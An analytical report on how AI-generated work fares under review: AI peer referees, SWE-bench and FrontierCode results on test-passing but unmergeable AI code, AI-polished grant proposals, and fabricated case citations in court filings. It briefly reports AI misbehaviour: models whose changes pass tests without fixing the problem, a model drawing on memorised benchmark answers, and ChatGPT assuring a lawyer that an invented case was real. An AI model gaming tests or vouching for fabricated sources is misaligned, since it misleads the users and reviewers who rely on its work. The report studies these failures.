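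Suppose the same AI referees the papers. It accepts every paper that agrees with its answer, but only half of those that disagree. It therefore accepts all 36 wrong papers and only 32 of the right ones, so most of the published papers are wrong.

Kuhle proves a general version of this for a large literature. Let q be the probability that a careful paper is right, and r the probability that the AI referee accepts a paper that disagrees with it. When the AI is wrong, the majority of published papers is still right only if the share of AI-written papers is below

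1 − 1/(q(1 + r))

With q = 0.8, the limit is 37.5% when the referee accepts everything (r = 1) and about 17% when r = 0.5. If r is below 0.25, the published majority repeats the AI's mistake even when nobody has used AI to write a paper.

If a paper with the wrong answer counts as unsound, the referee in the example has an acceptance ratio of 2 when the AI is wrong, so it favours unsound work. When the AI is right, the ratio is 0.5 and the referee improves the literature. An AI that is usually right could therefore have an excellent average record as a referee and still block the papers that would correct its mistakes.

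The result assumes that the AI referee can't tell a correct dissenting paper from an incorrect one. A referee that checks the data or runs the code can sometimes tell them apart, in which case the formula no longer applies. The most important thing to find out about AI referees is therefore whether they judge papers by their evidence or by their agreement with the AI's prior beliefs. None of the studies above tested this directly.

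Kuhle also assumes that all the AI-written papers give the same answer. If only half of them repeated the AI's answer and the rest were as reliable as careful papers, a literature without AI referees could tolerate an AI-written share of 75% instead of 37.5%. Real models agree only some of the time. Kuhle cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time.

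AI reviewers also repeat each other's criticisms more than human reviewers do. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found a 21% overlap between the criticisms of two AI reviewers and 3% between those of two humans. A second AI reviewer therefore usually adds less than a second person would, but it still adds something. Litvak's systems together caught 22 more errors than the best one did alone.

Kuhle proposes keeping an unrefereed preprint server and judging the state of a field from all the papers on it, which brings the limit back to 37.5%. But arXiv became less open to unrefereed work in October 2025. After a surge of AI-generated submissions, it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review.

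## When AI-written code passes its tests, is it fit to merge?

Code is easier to verify than a paper or a grant proposal because anyone can run it. Most software projects keep automated tests, short programs that run part of the software and compare the result with the right answer. A project can run thousands of them on a proposed change within minutes, and the submitter's writing skill doesn't affect the result.

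Passing the tests is usually only the first of two standards. A maintainer then reads the change and decides whether to merge it, considering whether it solves the whole problem, whether it alters parts of the software it should have left alone, and whether other programmers will be able to understand and modify the code in a few years. This review takes a skilled person's time, so a project that receives a lot of AI-written code has good reason to rely on the tests instead. How much faulty code is merged then depends on what the tests don't check.

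### A fix that passes every test

Suppose an online shop gives a discount to customers who type SAVE10, and a customer complains that save10 doesn't work. (The example is invented.) An AI agent proposes a fix that converts whatever the customer types to capitals before looking it up:

```
def find_discount(code):
    return discounts.get(code.upper())
```

The agent also adds a test that enters save10 and checks for a discount. The shop already had two tests, one for SAVE10 and one for a code that doesn't exist. All three now pass.

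| Code the customer types | Before the change | After the change | Does a test cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAVE10 | Discount | Discount | Yes |
| save10 | No discount | Discount | Yes |
| NONSENSE | No discount | No discount | Yes |
| Welcome5 | Discount | No discount | No |

Years ago the shop issued a discount code with lowercase letters, Welcome5, which worked until the change. Now the program converts it to WELCOME5, finds no such code and refuses the discount. The shop's phone app has its own copy of the function, which the agent didn't change, so save10 still fails there.

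A reviewer can check the agent's new test by running it on the old code, where it should fail. It does fail, so the test detects the bug the customer reported. But this check can't show that a test for Welcome5 is missing.

A maintainer who remembered the old codes would see the problem, but someone who read only the changed line would miss it, because nothing is wrong with the line itself. The same fix would be fine on the website if the shop had never issued a code with small letters. A reviewer can also mistake correct code for a bug. The conference organiser AI Engineer gives the example of a function that doesn't check whether its input is within bounds. This looks like a bug, but it can't cause a failure if every part of the program that calls the function already guarantees a valid input.

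Real projects have gaps like this in their tests. Huryn put 105 bugs into two working programs of about 28,000 and 60,000 lines, and the programs' tests still passed. Most were bugs that the developers had once fixed, which Huryn restored by undoing the fixes. Tests can therefore pass despite dozens of known bugs, but the collection can't show what share of bugs tests usually miss, because it was built so that the tests would pass.

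### What maintainers think of code that passed

The best measurements come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that AI companies long used to compare their models. Each problem is a real bug report or request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code from before the problem was fixed, and has to write its own fix. To succeed, the fix must pass two sets of hidden tests, a first set that fails on the old code and a second set that already passes on it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* says that if the first set passes, "this means the edit solves the issue".

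METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tested that assumption with people who decide whether code gets merged. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the problems. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers said whether they would merge each change or ask for more work, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

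METR's figures imply that the maintainers would have merged about 100 of the 265, or 38%. METR also gave them 47 of the human-written changes that had originally solved these problems. The projects had merged all 47 at the time, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Dividing 38% by 68% to adjust for this strictness gives 55%, so a little under half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests were unfit to merge. METR rounds this to "roughly half".

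The adjustment is rough. With only 47 human-written changes, the maintainers' true acceptance rate for good work could be from about 55% to 81%, so the share of test-passing AI changes that were unfit could be from about 31% to 54%. The calculation also assumes that maintainers never accept an unfit change. If they accepted one in ten, the unfit share would rise to 52%. On the other hand, some maintainers may have recognised the old human-written changes, which would have made the 68% acceptance rate too high and the AI changes look worse by comparison.

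METR also asked how close each change was to being mergeable, on a scale from 0% to 100%. This matters because two maintainers can disagree about the last details of a change that both think is nearly ready. About 85% of the human-written changes scored at least 80%. When METR used that lower bar instead of the decision to merge, the AI models still did only about half as well as their test results suggested, so fussiness over details isn't the main explanation for the gap.

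Some conditions favoured the AI. Maintainers normally expect a change to come with its own tests, but METR told them to overlook missing ones. The maintainers also knew that every change had passed an automated check. Other conditions made the task harder than ordinary work, because the models had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas a human contributor usually gets to revise. METR thinks better instructions or a round of feedback could fix many of the problems, and it draws no conclusion about the models' capabilities.

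### Wrong, harmful or just badly written

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes did not fix the problem, or fixed it but broke something else. Others worked, but the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two are faults in the program's behavior, which better tests could in principle have caught.

The kinds of failure changed as models improved. Maintainers accepted more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more changes that passed the tests without fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more success with maintainers, though more of its failures were due to code quality, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved. GPT-5 wrote noticeably poorer code than the Anthropic models of its time.

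These models are all from 2024 and 2025, and they have several successors. The fixes were also small, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions. This makes the rejections more surprising, since there was little room to go wrong, but it also means that the maintainers could often have written the fixes themselves. Suppose, hypothetically, that a review takes 20 minutes and writing the same fix takes the maintainer 45. If the maintainer merges 38% of submissions, each merged change takes about 53 minutes of reviewing. The project would then be better off without the submissions, even though more than a third of them are good enough to merge. The submitter, who may have spent two minutes typing a request to an AI agent, doesn't do any of that reviewing.

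### Tests that turn away correct code

Tests can also reject correct code. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and published an audit of it, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The audit covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them, about 82 problems. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed. If the other 362 problems were flawless, the overall share would be 16%.

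The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required the solution to be written one way. In one problem, the task was to change a tool that draws diagrams of programs so that it took account of the types programmers had noted in their code. The person who originally solved it had created a function called get_annotation, and the tests loaded a function with that name, which the problem's description never mentioned. A model could write a correct solution, give its function another name, and fail before the tests checked what the function did.

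In another 18.8% of the audited problems, the tests checked for things the problem description didn't ask for. For example, one human-written change fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function. The description mentioned only one of them, but the tests checked all three, so models often fixed that fault and still failed.

A model can pass tests like these if it has seen the answer. The problems and their solutions are on public websites that AI companies use for training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a setting called edit_only, which the description didn't ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the release notes for a later version of the software. On such a problem, a model that remembers the original solution is more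 likely to pass than one that solves the problem as written.

METR found far fewer mistakes of this kind. Its maintainers reviewed 31 AI-written changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix. The results differ partly because OpenAI picked out the problems most likely to be flawed. OpenAI also counted a problem if its tests *could* reject a correct solution, while METR counted only cases where they had rejected one that a maintainer would accept. METR's sample is also small, so its result is compatible with a true rate as high as about 19%.

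METR's numbers are enough to roughly estimate the tests' acceptance ratio, which was rarely possible for journals in earlier sections. Five models each attempted 95 problems. Of these 475 attempts, 265 passed the tests and 210 failed. The table is based on the assumption that 55% of the changes that passed and one in 27 of those that failed were fit to merge.

| | Passed the tests | Failed the tests | Share that passed |
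|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to merge | 146 | 8 | 95% |
| Unfit to merge | 119 | 202 | 37% |

The ratio is 0.39, so an unfit change was about two-fifths as likely to pass as a fit one. If 19% of the changes that failed the tests were actually fit, the ratio would be 0.52. Either way, unfit changes were clearly less likely to pass. But if a project had merged every change that passed, 45% of what it merged would have been unfit, because the models submitted so much unfit code.

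In a working project, a maintainer who sees a good change fail because of a function's name can correct the test, but nothing draws attention to a bad change that passes. Submitters can also usually see a real project's tests, and can keep asking an AI agent for new versions until one passes. A benchmark's hidden tests prevent this, so the pass-through rate of 37% could be higher in practice.

### Newer tests, similar trouble

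When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a harder set of problems called SWE-Bench Pro. Within eight months, the best models' success rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this set too, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Software first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, with a researcher making the final decision, and five engineers separately reviewed the same tasks. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27% of the whole set), and the engineers found 249 (34%).

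This audit also looked for tests that check too little, so that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose this as the main flaw in 9.4% of the tasks, or about 69. Like the test for save10, these tests make correct checks but leave some out. The figure counts tasks, so it doesn't measure the share of faulty solutions that got through. A task with weak tests may still get mostly good solutions, and METR's maintainers rejected far more than one in ten changes for reasons that included style.

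### Putting a maintainer's judgement into a test

A maintainer can't review every attempt by every new model, so the company Cognition tried to write maintainers' standards down. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers of well-known open-source projects built 150 programming tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. For every task, the maintainer listed the requirements a change must meet before they would merge it, along with features that would improve it but weren't essential. A change that fails any essential requirement, which the designers call a blocker, scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on which of the listed features it has, weighted by importance.

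Ordinary tests check some of the requirements. Others need different methods:

- To see whether the AI's own tests are any use, the benchmark runs them on the old code, where they must fail.
- To see whether the change goes beyond the task, it checks which files the AI altered and how many lines it added.
- To avoid rejecting a good solution over a function's name, a language model first adapts the tests to the names that the AI chose.
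- To judge readability and design, a language model compares the code with the maintainer's written description of what is acceptable.

One task shows how code can behave correctly and still be unfit to merge. The maintainer wanted a single function to handle all of a program's warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly to the screen. The user sees the same text either way, so no test of the program's current behaviour could have caught the problem. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each will go there and the rest will still go to the screen. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the whole change scored zero.

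Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, raises the standard with 43% more essential requirements and tasks that involve larger changes. It also puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means doing what a competent programmer would do without being told. In one example, the AI has to fix the bug described in the request and also find and fix the same bug in a closely related part of the program. The agent that forgot the shop's phone app would fail this kind of requirement.

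Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, the two best results at the launch. Each score is lower than the share of changes good enough to merge, because a change that meets the essential requirements can still lose points for style. If the changes that met those requirements earned 80% of the available points on average, about 57% of Opus 5.5's attempts would be good enough to merge.

Models are getting better at this quickly. In June, the top score on the first version's 50 hardest tasks was 13.4%, by Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports 29.3% for Fable 5 later that month. The 2.0 scores come from different tasks, so they can't be compared directly with these, but METR's estimate that about half of test-passing code is unfit to merge is probably out of date for the best models.

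That may be closer to the truth for cheaper models. On the previous version of FrontierCode, Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 44.2%, a gap of about 10 percentage points. On the new version, Opus 5.5 lost 9 points and Kimi K3 lost more than 26, so the gap grew to 28. Some of the increase must come from the larger tasks, but it fits the idea that an undemanding standard makes weak and strong submitters look much the same, and a project can't choose which model its contributors use.

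Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and says the problem is unsolved, so a benchmark on which most models do badly is useful publicity for it. Its claim that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-Bench Pro comes from its own analysis. A list of requirements also can't capture all of a maintainer's judgement. The maintainer writes the list in advance, so a change that is bad in a way nobody foresaw can pass, just as it can with tests. To reduce this risk, the task writers try to get a bad solution through, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might.

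### Maintainers miss things too

So far the maintainer's decision has served as the right answer, but maintainers also merge faulty code. Every FrontierCode task comes with a model solution, usually based on the change the project merged. While preparing version 2.0, Cognition's reviewers frequently found that these merged changes mishandled unusual cases. The final model solution differs from the project's version in 80% of the tasks, though not every difference corrects an error, since some tasks ask for something slightly different from the original change. During the audit, an AI agent also discovered a security vulnerability in one merged change, which Cognition reported to the project.

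METR's maintainers showed the same unreliability when they rejected almost a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted years earlier. Some of those rejections may have been right, since standards rise and a maintainer reviewing an old change may notice a fault that a colleague missed. METR's study design can't separate these cases from simple disagreement.

As the security flaw shows, AI can help with the second standard as well as make it harder to maintain. But it seems less good at noticing what is missing. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the AI agents and the engineers disagreed most over tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the main flaw in 9.4% of the tasks and the agents in only 4.1%, though the engineers were also more willing to call tasks broken in general, which may explain part of the gap. Similarly, in Litvak's experiment with psychology papers,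 the only planted errors that every AI reviewer missed were deleted passages. If the pattern holds, an AI reviewer would be more likely to notice a badly written test for save10 than a missing test for Welcome5.

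## Do grant panels reward AI-polished proposals?

A software maintainer can test a proposed fix by running it, but a grant panel has to judge work that nobody has done yet. Suppose a team wants money to test a drug on 400 patients. The panel can check that the cited papers exist, that the team's earlier results in mice match its data, and that its members have run trials before, but not whether 400 patients will volunteer or the drug will work. The proposal would be unsound if the mouse results were wrong or the hospital saw only 50 suitable patients a year, but reviewers couldn't discover either problem from the proposal alone.

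Funders have made applicants responsible for any factual errors that AI tools introduce, according to *Navigating AI in funding* (2026) by DORA, an organisation that promotes better ways of assessing research. But somebody still has to find those errors. Funders also learn little from experience, because they see results only from the projects they chose, and a well-planned project can fail.

### How far do reviewers agree?

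Nobody knows the right score for a proposal, so researchers usually study whether reviewers agree. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. They estimated the reliability of the scores, which is the share of the variation that comes from differences between applications rather than from who reviewed them or from chance. A single reviewer's score had a reliability of only 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder.

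Averaging several scores helps because reviewers' individual quirks partly cancel out. If one reviewer's score has reliability r, the average of k reviewers' scores has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

At the Norwegian Cancer Society, a single review has a reliability (r) of 0.29. An application gets 4.7 reviews on average, which gives its average score a reliability of about 0.65, below the usual threshold of 0.75 for good reliability. The society would need eight reviewers per application to reach that threshold, and the Foundation Dam, another of the four funders, would need 14.

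Consistent differences between reviewers, such as some being stricter than others, accounted for only 3% of the variation in how much they disagreed. Reviewers mostly disagreed about particular applications, and those chosen for their expertise disagreed roughly 15% more than average.

Luck in the choice of reviewers affects who wins grants. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an Australian study of 2,705 applications, of which 620 won grants. When the researchers simulated different draws of reviewers, 59% of the winners sometimes lost, and only 9% of all the applications won every time.

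The most pessimistic result comes from Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. Reviewers showed no agreement when they scored 25 proposals, all of them funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, point out that a sample of only funded proposals leaves out the large differences in quality on which reviewers would agree. They found agreement above 0.6 when they used applications of every quality.

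Reviewers seem able to tell weak proposals from strong ones, but not to rank the strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal deserved funding for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Some of that gap would appear even if reviewers scored at random, provided most scores fell short of the funding line. Discussion doesn't solve the problem. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) report that it raised agreement within panels from 0.08 to 0.67 but left agreement between panels at about zero.

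A proposal with an obvious flaw would therefore probably do badly however well it reads. Polish could matter more near the funding line. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a reanalysis of NIH grants in which scores between the top 2% and the top 20% barely predicted later success. NIH's funding line usually falls within that range, between the top 10% and 20%.

Reviewers agree more in some other schemes. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) found that reviewers mostly agreed in an earlier round of Marie Curie Actions, an EU research programme.

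### More applications for about the same number of grants

Compared with 2022, twelve research funders received 17% more applications in 2024 and 57% more in 2025, according to *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which works with funders to study how they operate. Those figures imply growth of about 34% in 2025 alone. The increase since 2022 ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

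Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who led the analysis, think AI caused much of the growth, but Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) quotes their warning that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint exactly whether or how" AI affected the number and quality of applications. Researchers may also apply more often because they have lost other funding or a scheme has changed its rules. Better AI tools could explain why the jump came in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, but so could anything else that changed that year.

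Marie Curie applications rose from 10,360 in 2024 to about 17,000 in 2025, Science|Business reports in *"Coin toss" competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded*. The number of awards hardly changed, so the success rate fell from 16.4% to 9.6%, and some proposals that scored 97 out of 100 were not funded. Rees and Wilsdon found that only 5% of applications fell below the quality threshold in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018. Applicants may have planned better projects, or reviewers may have given higher scores to projects that were only better written.

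When so many proposals score in the nineties, a single point can decide the result, so a preference for polish that was once too small to matter could change who wins. Funders can limit the surge in applications with caps, resubmission bans or lotteries, but none of these would show whether AI had helped the winners.

### Did AI-assisted proposals win more often?

To find out, researchers need the losing proposals too, which universities and funders normally keep confidential. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, obtained winning and losing proposals from two large US universities. About 4,100 were to NIH and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields of science, with requested start dates from 2021 to 2025. The researchers also analysed the public abstracts of about 131,000 grants the two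 agencies had awarded.

They detected AI text much as Kusumegi and colleagues did, using abstracts from 2021 that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. They then estimated what share of the sentences in each later abstract looked AI-modified. The abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no AI text and one with about 10% to 15%.

The main analysis compares proposals by the same investigator, which removes lasting differences in talent or reputation, and adjusts for year, field and the amount requested. The table compares proposals and awards at the 75th percentile of AI use with those at the 25th.

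| Outcome with more AI text | NIH | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of funding | About 4 percentage points higher | No detectable difference |
| Position of awards in a ranking by how much they differ from the previous year's awards | About 4 percentile points lower | About 5 percentile points lower |
| Publications in the first one or two years of a grant | About 5% more | No detectable difference |
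| Publications among the 5% most cited | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

A four-percentage-point advantage is substantial. NIH funded only about 20% of established investigators who applied for its standard research grants in 2025, according to *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*, an item from AONL, an association of nurse leaders. Four more points would mean a fifth more awards for the same number of proposals. An applicant who also saved time could submit more proposals, and would benefit from doing so even if an agency's panels neither favored nor penalized AI text.

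The size of the advantage is uncertain, though. The standard error implies a range of roughly 2 to 6 points, but the true range may be wider because the analysis counts a proposal once for each investigator and field. About 1,800 NIH proposals became 5,632 observations, and co-investigators on the same proposal share one result.

The advantage also appears only when the team compares proposals from the same investigator. Across all NIH proposals, adjusting for year and field, those with more AI text did only about 1 point better, which could easily be chance. Perhaps the people who used AI most had lower success rates to begin with, which would hide its benefit when all proposals are compared.

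The contrast between the agencies is weaker than it looks in the table. The NSF sample is small, and its result is compatible with an advantage as large as NIH's. A rough calculation from the two estimates and their standard errors shows that the difference between them is not statistically significant either. So the evidence doesn't establish that NIH and NSF panels respond differently to AI text.

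### Better writing, a taste for polish, or different projects?

Qian and colleagues found that abstracts with more AI text had longer sentences and longer words, so simpler prose is unlikely to explain any funding advantage. The abstracts could still have been better organised, because the readability formula measures only sentence and word length. If AI does help applicants explain good ideas more clearly, panels would be right to fund more of them.

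Panels might instead reward the polish itself. The words that most clearly marked AI text included "crucial", "innovative" and "pivotal". Qian and colleagues cite earlier studies that linked promotional words like these to funding success. When they removed 139 promotional words from the analysis, their estimates of AI use hardly changed, so the AI text differs in other ways too. Reviewers could be responding to any of these differences.

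AI-assisted winners at NIH went on to publish slightly more than other winners. This counts a little against the idea that panels funded weak projects because they read well, since weak projects should achieve less. But investigators who use AI for proposals probably also use it for papers, which may have raised their publication counts. Publishing more also doesn't necessarily mean doing better research, since careless laboratories published more than careful ones in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation.

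The third possibility is that investigators propose different projects when they use more AI. Qian and colleagues used a language model trained on scientific papers to measure how far each abstract was from everything the same agency had funded the year before. At both agencies, proposals with more AI text were closer to that earlier work. To see whether AI wording alone could explain this, the team measured the same distance for 6,000 abstracts from 2021, before and after GPT-3.5 rewrote them. The rewriting barely changed the average distance, which suggests that the projects themselves were more conventional.

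Grant panels may well favour conventional projects over innovative ones. Wang cites a review of 105 studies which concluded that the clearest effect of grant peer review is a bias against innovative work. If so, AI could raise applicants' chances by steering them towards safer ideas, even if reviewers ignored the prose. Investigators may also choose a safe project first and then use AI to write it up.

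This explanation has the most direct support, but it remains uncertain. When the team used Gemini instead of GPT-3.5 to identify AI text, the link between AI text and conventional projects was no longer statistically significant. NSF proposals became more similar to earlier awards with no detectable gain in funding. The published regressions also don't compare the success of proposals that were equally similar to earlier awards, so they can't show how much of the NIH advantage comes from the choice of project.

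Another explanation is that researchers use AI to revise rejected proposals, which may then succeed because they answer the reviewers' objections. The analysis doesn't separate resubmissions from first attempts. The title of Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) therefore makes a causal claim that the evidence doesn't establish. Qian and colleagues describe the results as correlations.

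### Why winning proposals can't show a preference

A much larger dataset covers only funded proposals. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) searched 221,425 abstracts from late 2017 to mid-2026 for 68 words and phrases that AI tends to overuse. After ChatGPT's release, their frequency rose by 52% at NSF, 27% at NIH and 54% at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder. Abstracts and sentences hardly changed in length, so longer texts don't explain the rise.

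As with audits of published papers, these figures can't show whether AI-assisted proposals win more often than others. Suppose a panel receives 1,000 proposals and funds 200, of which 60 contain AI text. Whether it favoured AI depends on how many of the 1,000 contained AI text:

| Submitted proposals with AI text | Share of these funded | Share of other proposals funded |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 40% | 16% |
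| 300 | 20% | 20% |
| 500 | 12% | 28% |

The list of winners is the same in every row. The confidential proposals show a detectable advantage for AI text only at NIH, although Naser's figures might suggest that NSF favours it more than NIH does.

The word counts are also becoming harder to interpret. They have fallen from their peaks at NSF and UKRI but are still rising at NIH. Naser suggests that newer models may use fewer of the telltale words, or that applicants may have learned to avoid them, so a fall in the counts doesn't mean people use less AI.

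### Would a preference for AI text favour unsound proposals?

Even if NIH panels do prefer AI text, they don't necessarily prefer unsound proposals. None of these studies checked whether proposals contained errors.

The preference would favour unsound work only if unsound proposals contained more AI text than sound ones. Suppose 70% of unsound proposals and 50% of sound ones are AI-assisted. A panel that notices no errors and funds 24% of AI-assisted proposals and 20% of the rest would fund 22.8% of the unsound proposals and 22% of the sound ones, an acceptance ratio of 1.04. If the panel spotted serious errors in 4% of the unsound proposals it would otherwise have funded, the ratio would fall below 1.

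A randomised trial could measure the real ratio. With applicants' permission, researchers would prepare four versions of each genuine proposal: sound and plain, sound and polished, flawed and plain, flawed and polished. The polished versions would make the same claims as the plain ones, and each panel would see only one version. The trial would show whether polish raises scores and whether it makes flaws harder to notice. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) similarly altered features such as the budget, the timeline and the team's competence in six UK engineering and physical science proposals. They were testing AI reviewers, but human panels could assess such proposals too.

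The trial would need about 1,700 funding decisions on polished proposals and 1,700 on plain ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the funding rate from 20% to 24%. Comparing scores instead of yes-or-no decisions would probably reduce that number.

Funders could also learn more from the proposals they already hold. UKRI plans to compare its past decisions with what AI would have concluded from the same applications. That will show how often the two agree, but not which was right. UKRI could also take a random sample of funded and rejected proposals and check their references, preliminary data and claims about the team against outside records. It could then estimate how often its panels fund proposals with errors in these areas and how often they fund proposals without them.

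## Why do invented cases still reach judges?

A court can look up a cited case in minutes, whereas a grant panel has little to check a proposal against. The lawyers on both sides also have reason to check the citation before the court does, because a lawyer who signs a document with a false citation risks punishment and the opposing lawyer gains by exposing it. Courts should therefore be better than most institutions at stopping fabricated references.

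Suppose, hypothetically, that AI tools put an invented case into each of 1,000 draft briefs. If the lawyers who sign them catch 70%, they file the other 300. If opponents catch 70% of those, 90 remain, and judges who catch 70% of the rest miss only 27. But a judge who looks up only the cases an opponent complains about will miss all 90, or all 300 if nobody opposes the motions.

### The duty to check

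Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who files a document in a US federal trial court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the law supports their argument. The rule applies to people who represent themselves as well as to lawyers.

The first widely known breach involving AI was *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case. The airline's lawyers listed seven decisions in the other side's brief that they couldn't find. According to Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker*, which a legal data company compiled from court orders, one of the lawyers responsible had asked ChatGPT about an invented case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and ChatGPT had told him it was real. The judge found that he and a colleague had deliberately avoided learning the truth and misled the court. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

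The judge also attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to the ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial legal databases, then loaded the opinion's full text. They removed it within days, but until then a lawyer who looked up the fake case could have found it there.

The English High Court described a similar duty in June 2025, ruling on two cases together, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*. It held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. In *Al-Haroun*, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The client had done the research, and the solicitor had not checked it. The court thought guidance alone would not prevent such failures and called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures.

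### What the count includes

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the most widely used record, a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database contained 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026.

Of the 2,184 cases counted as of 12 October, 1,492 were in the United States. Vaquill counted 885 US cases involving people without lawyers and 587 involving lawyers. The lawyers' cases rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 confirmed, suspected or disputed incidents, up from the two or three known in February 2025. People without lawyers account for 64% of them and lawyers for 18%, and the rest are mixed or unclear.

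Charlotin includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. A few entries involve allegations that no court confirmed. Many entries record only a warning, so the total is not a count of punishments.

Charlotin's database mostly covers fabrications that somebody noticed, so it misses those that went undetected. It can't give a pass-through rate, and neither can the audits of published papers, which mostly missed the fabrications that editors stopped.

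Many cases also go unrecorded because they are in state courts. In June 2026 the database had about 720 US federal cases and 340 from state courts, although state trial courts handle the overwhelming majority of US cases. Those courts' opinions rarely reach Westlaw, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025). State cases may involve fewer legal citations on average, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

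Even a judge who suspects a problem may not investigate it. In a Kansas case from January 2026, the court gave a warning without establishing whether the brief contained invented material. Charlotin's checking software then found at least two fabrications and several misdescribed cases.

### Has anyone checked filings at random?

A random sample of briefs would avoid these problems. Researchers could look up every cited case and read the rulings to see how often a judge had relied on an invented one. They could also estimate an acceptance ratio by comparing the briefs that cited invented cases with those whose citations were sound. No published study appears to have done this.

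The closest study is *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, by Shah and Levy (2026), who drew a random sample of 1,600 federal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, from 2019 to 2026. The share with AI-generated text rose from almost nothing to more than 18% in 2026, according to Reason's *Apparent Surge in Self-Represented Litigation Using AI*. But Shah and Levy checked for AI-generated text, not for false citations. Even if they had checked the citations, the results would tell us little about briefs, because complaints mainly set out facts.

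Estimates of how many legal filings are written with AI depend heavily on the detector's settings. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Stanford study of 127,518 complaints from four county courts. On one sample, changing a single setting raised the share flagged as AI-written from about 10% to about 98%, so the researchers calibrated their estimates against documented cases. They estimated that the share of lawyers' complaints written with AI help in Santa Clara County, California, rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. If that is typical, known fabrications involve only a small fraction of the AI-assisted documents that lawyers file. That could mean most lawyers check their work, or that courts miss most of the errors.

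### Lawyers who think somebody else has checked

Lawyers often sign documents that others drafted. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California case, a lawyer prepared an outline with several AI tools, and lawyers at a second firm used the outline in a brief without checking it. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the authorities did not exist. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, three lawyers signed motions that cited nine cases, eight of them invented. One of the lawyers had drafted the motions with his firm's AI platform, and the other two signed without reviewing them.

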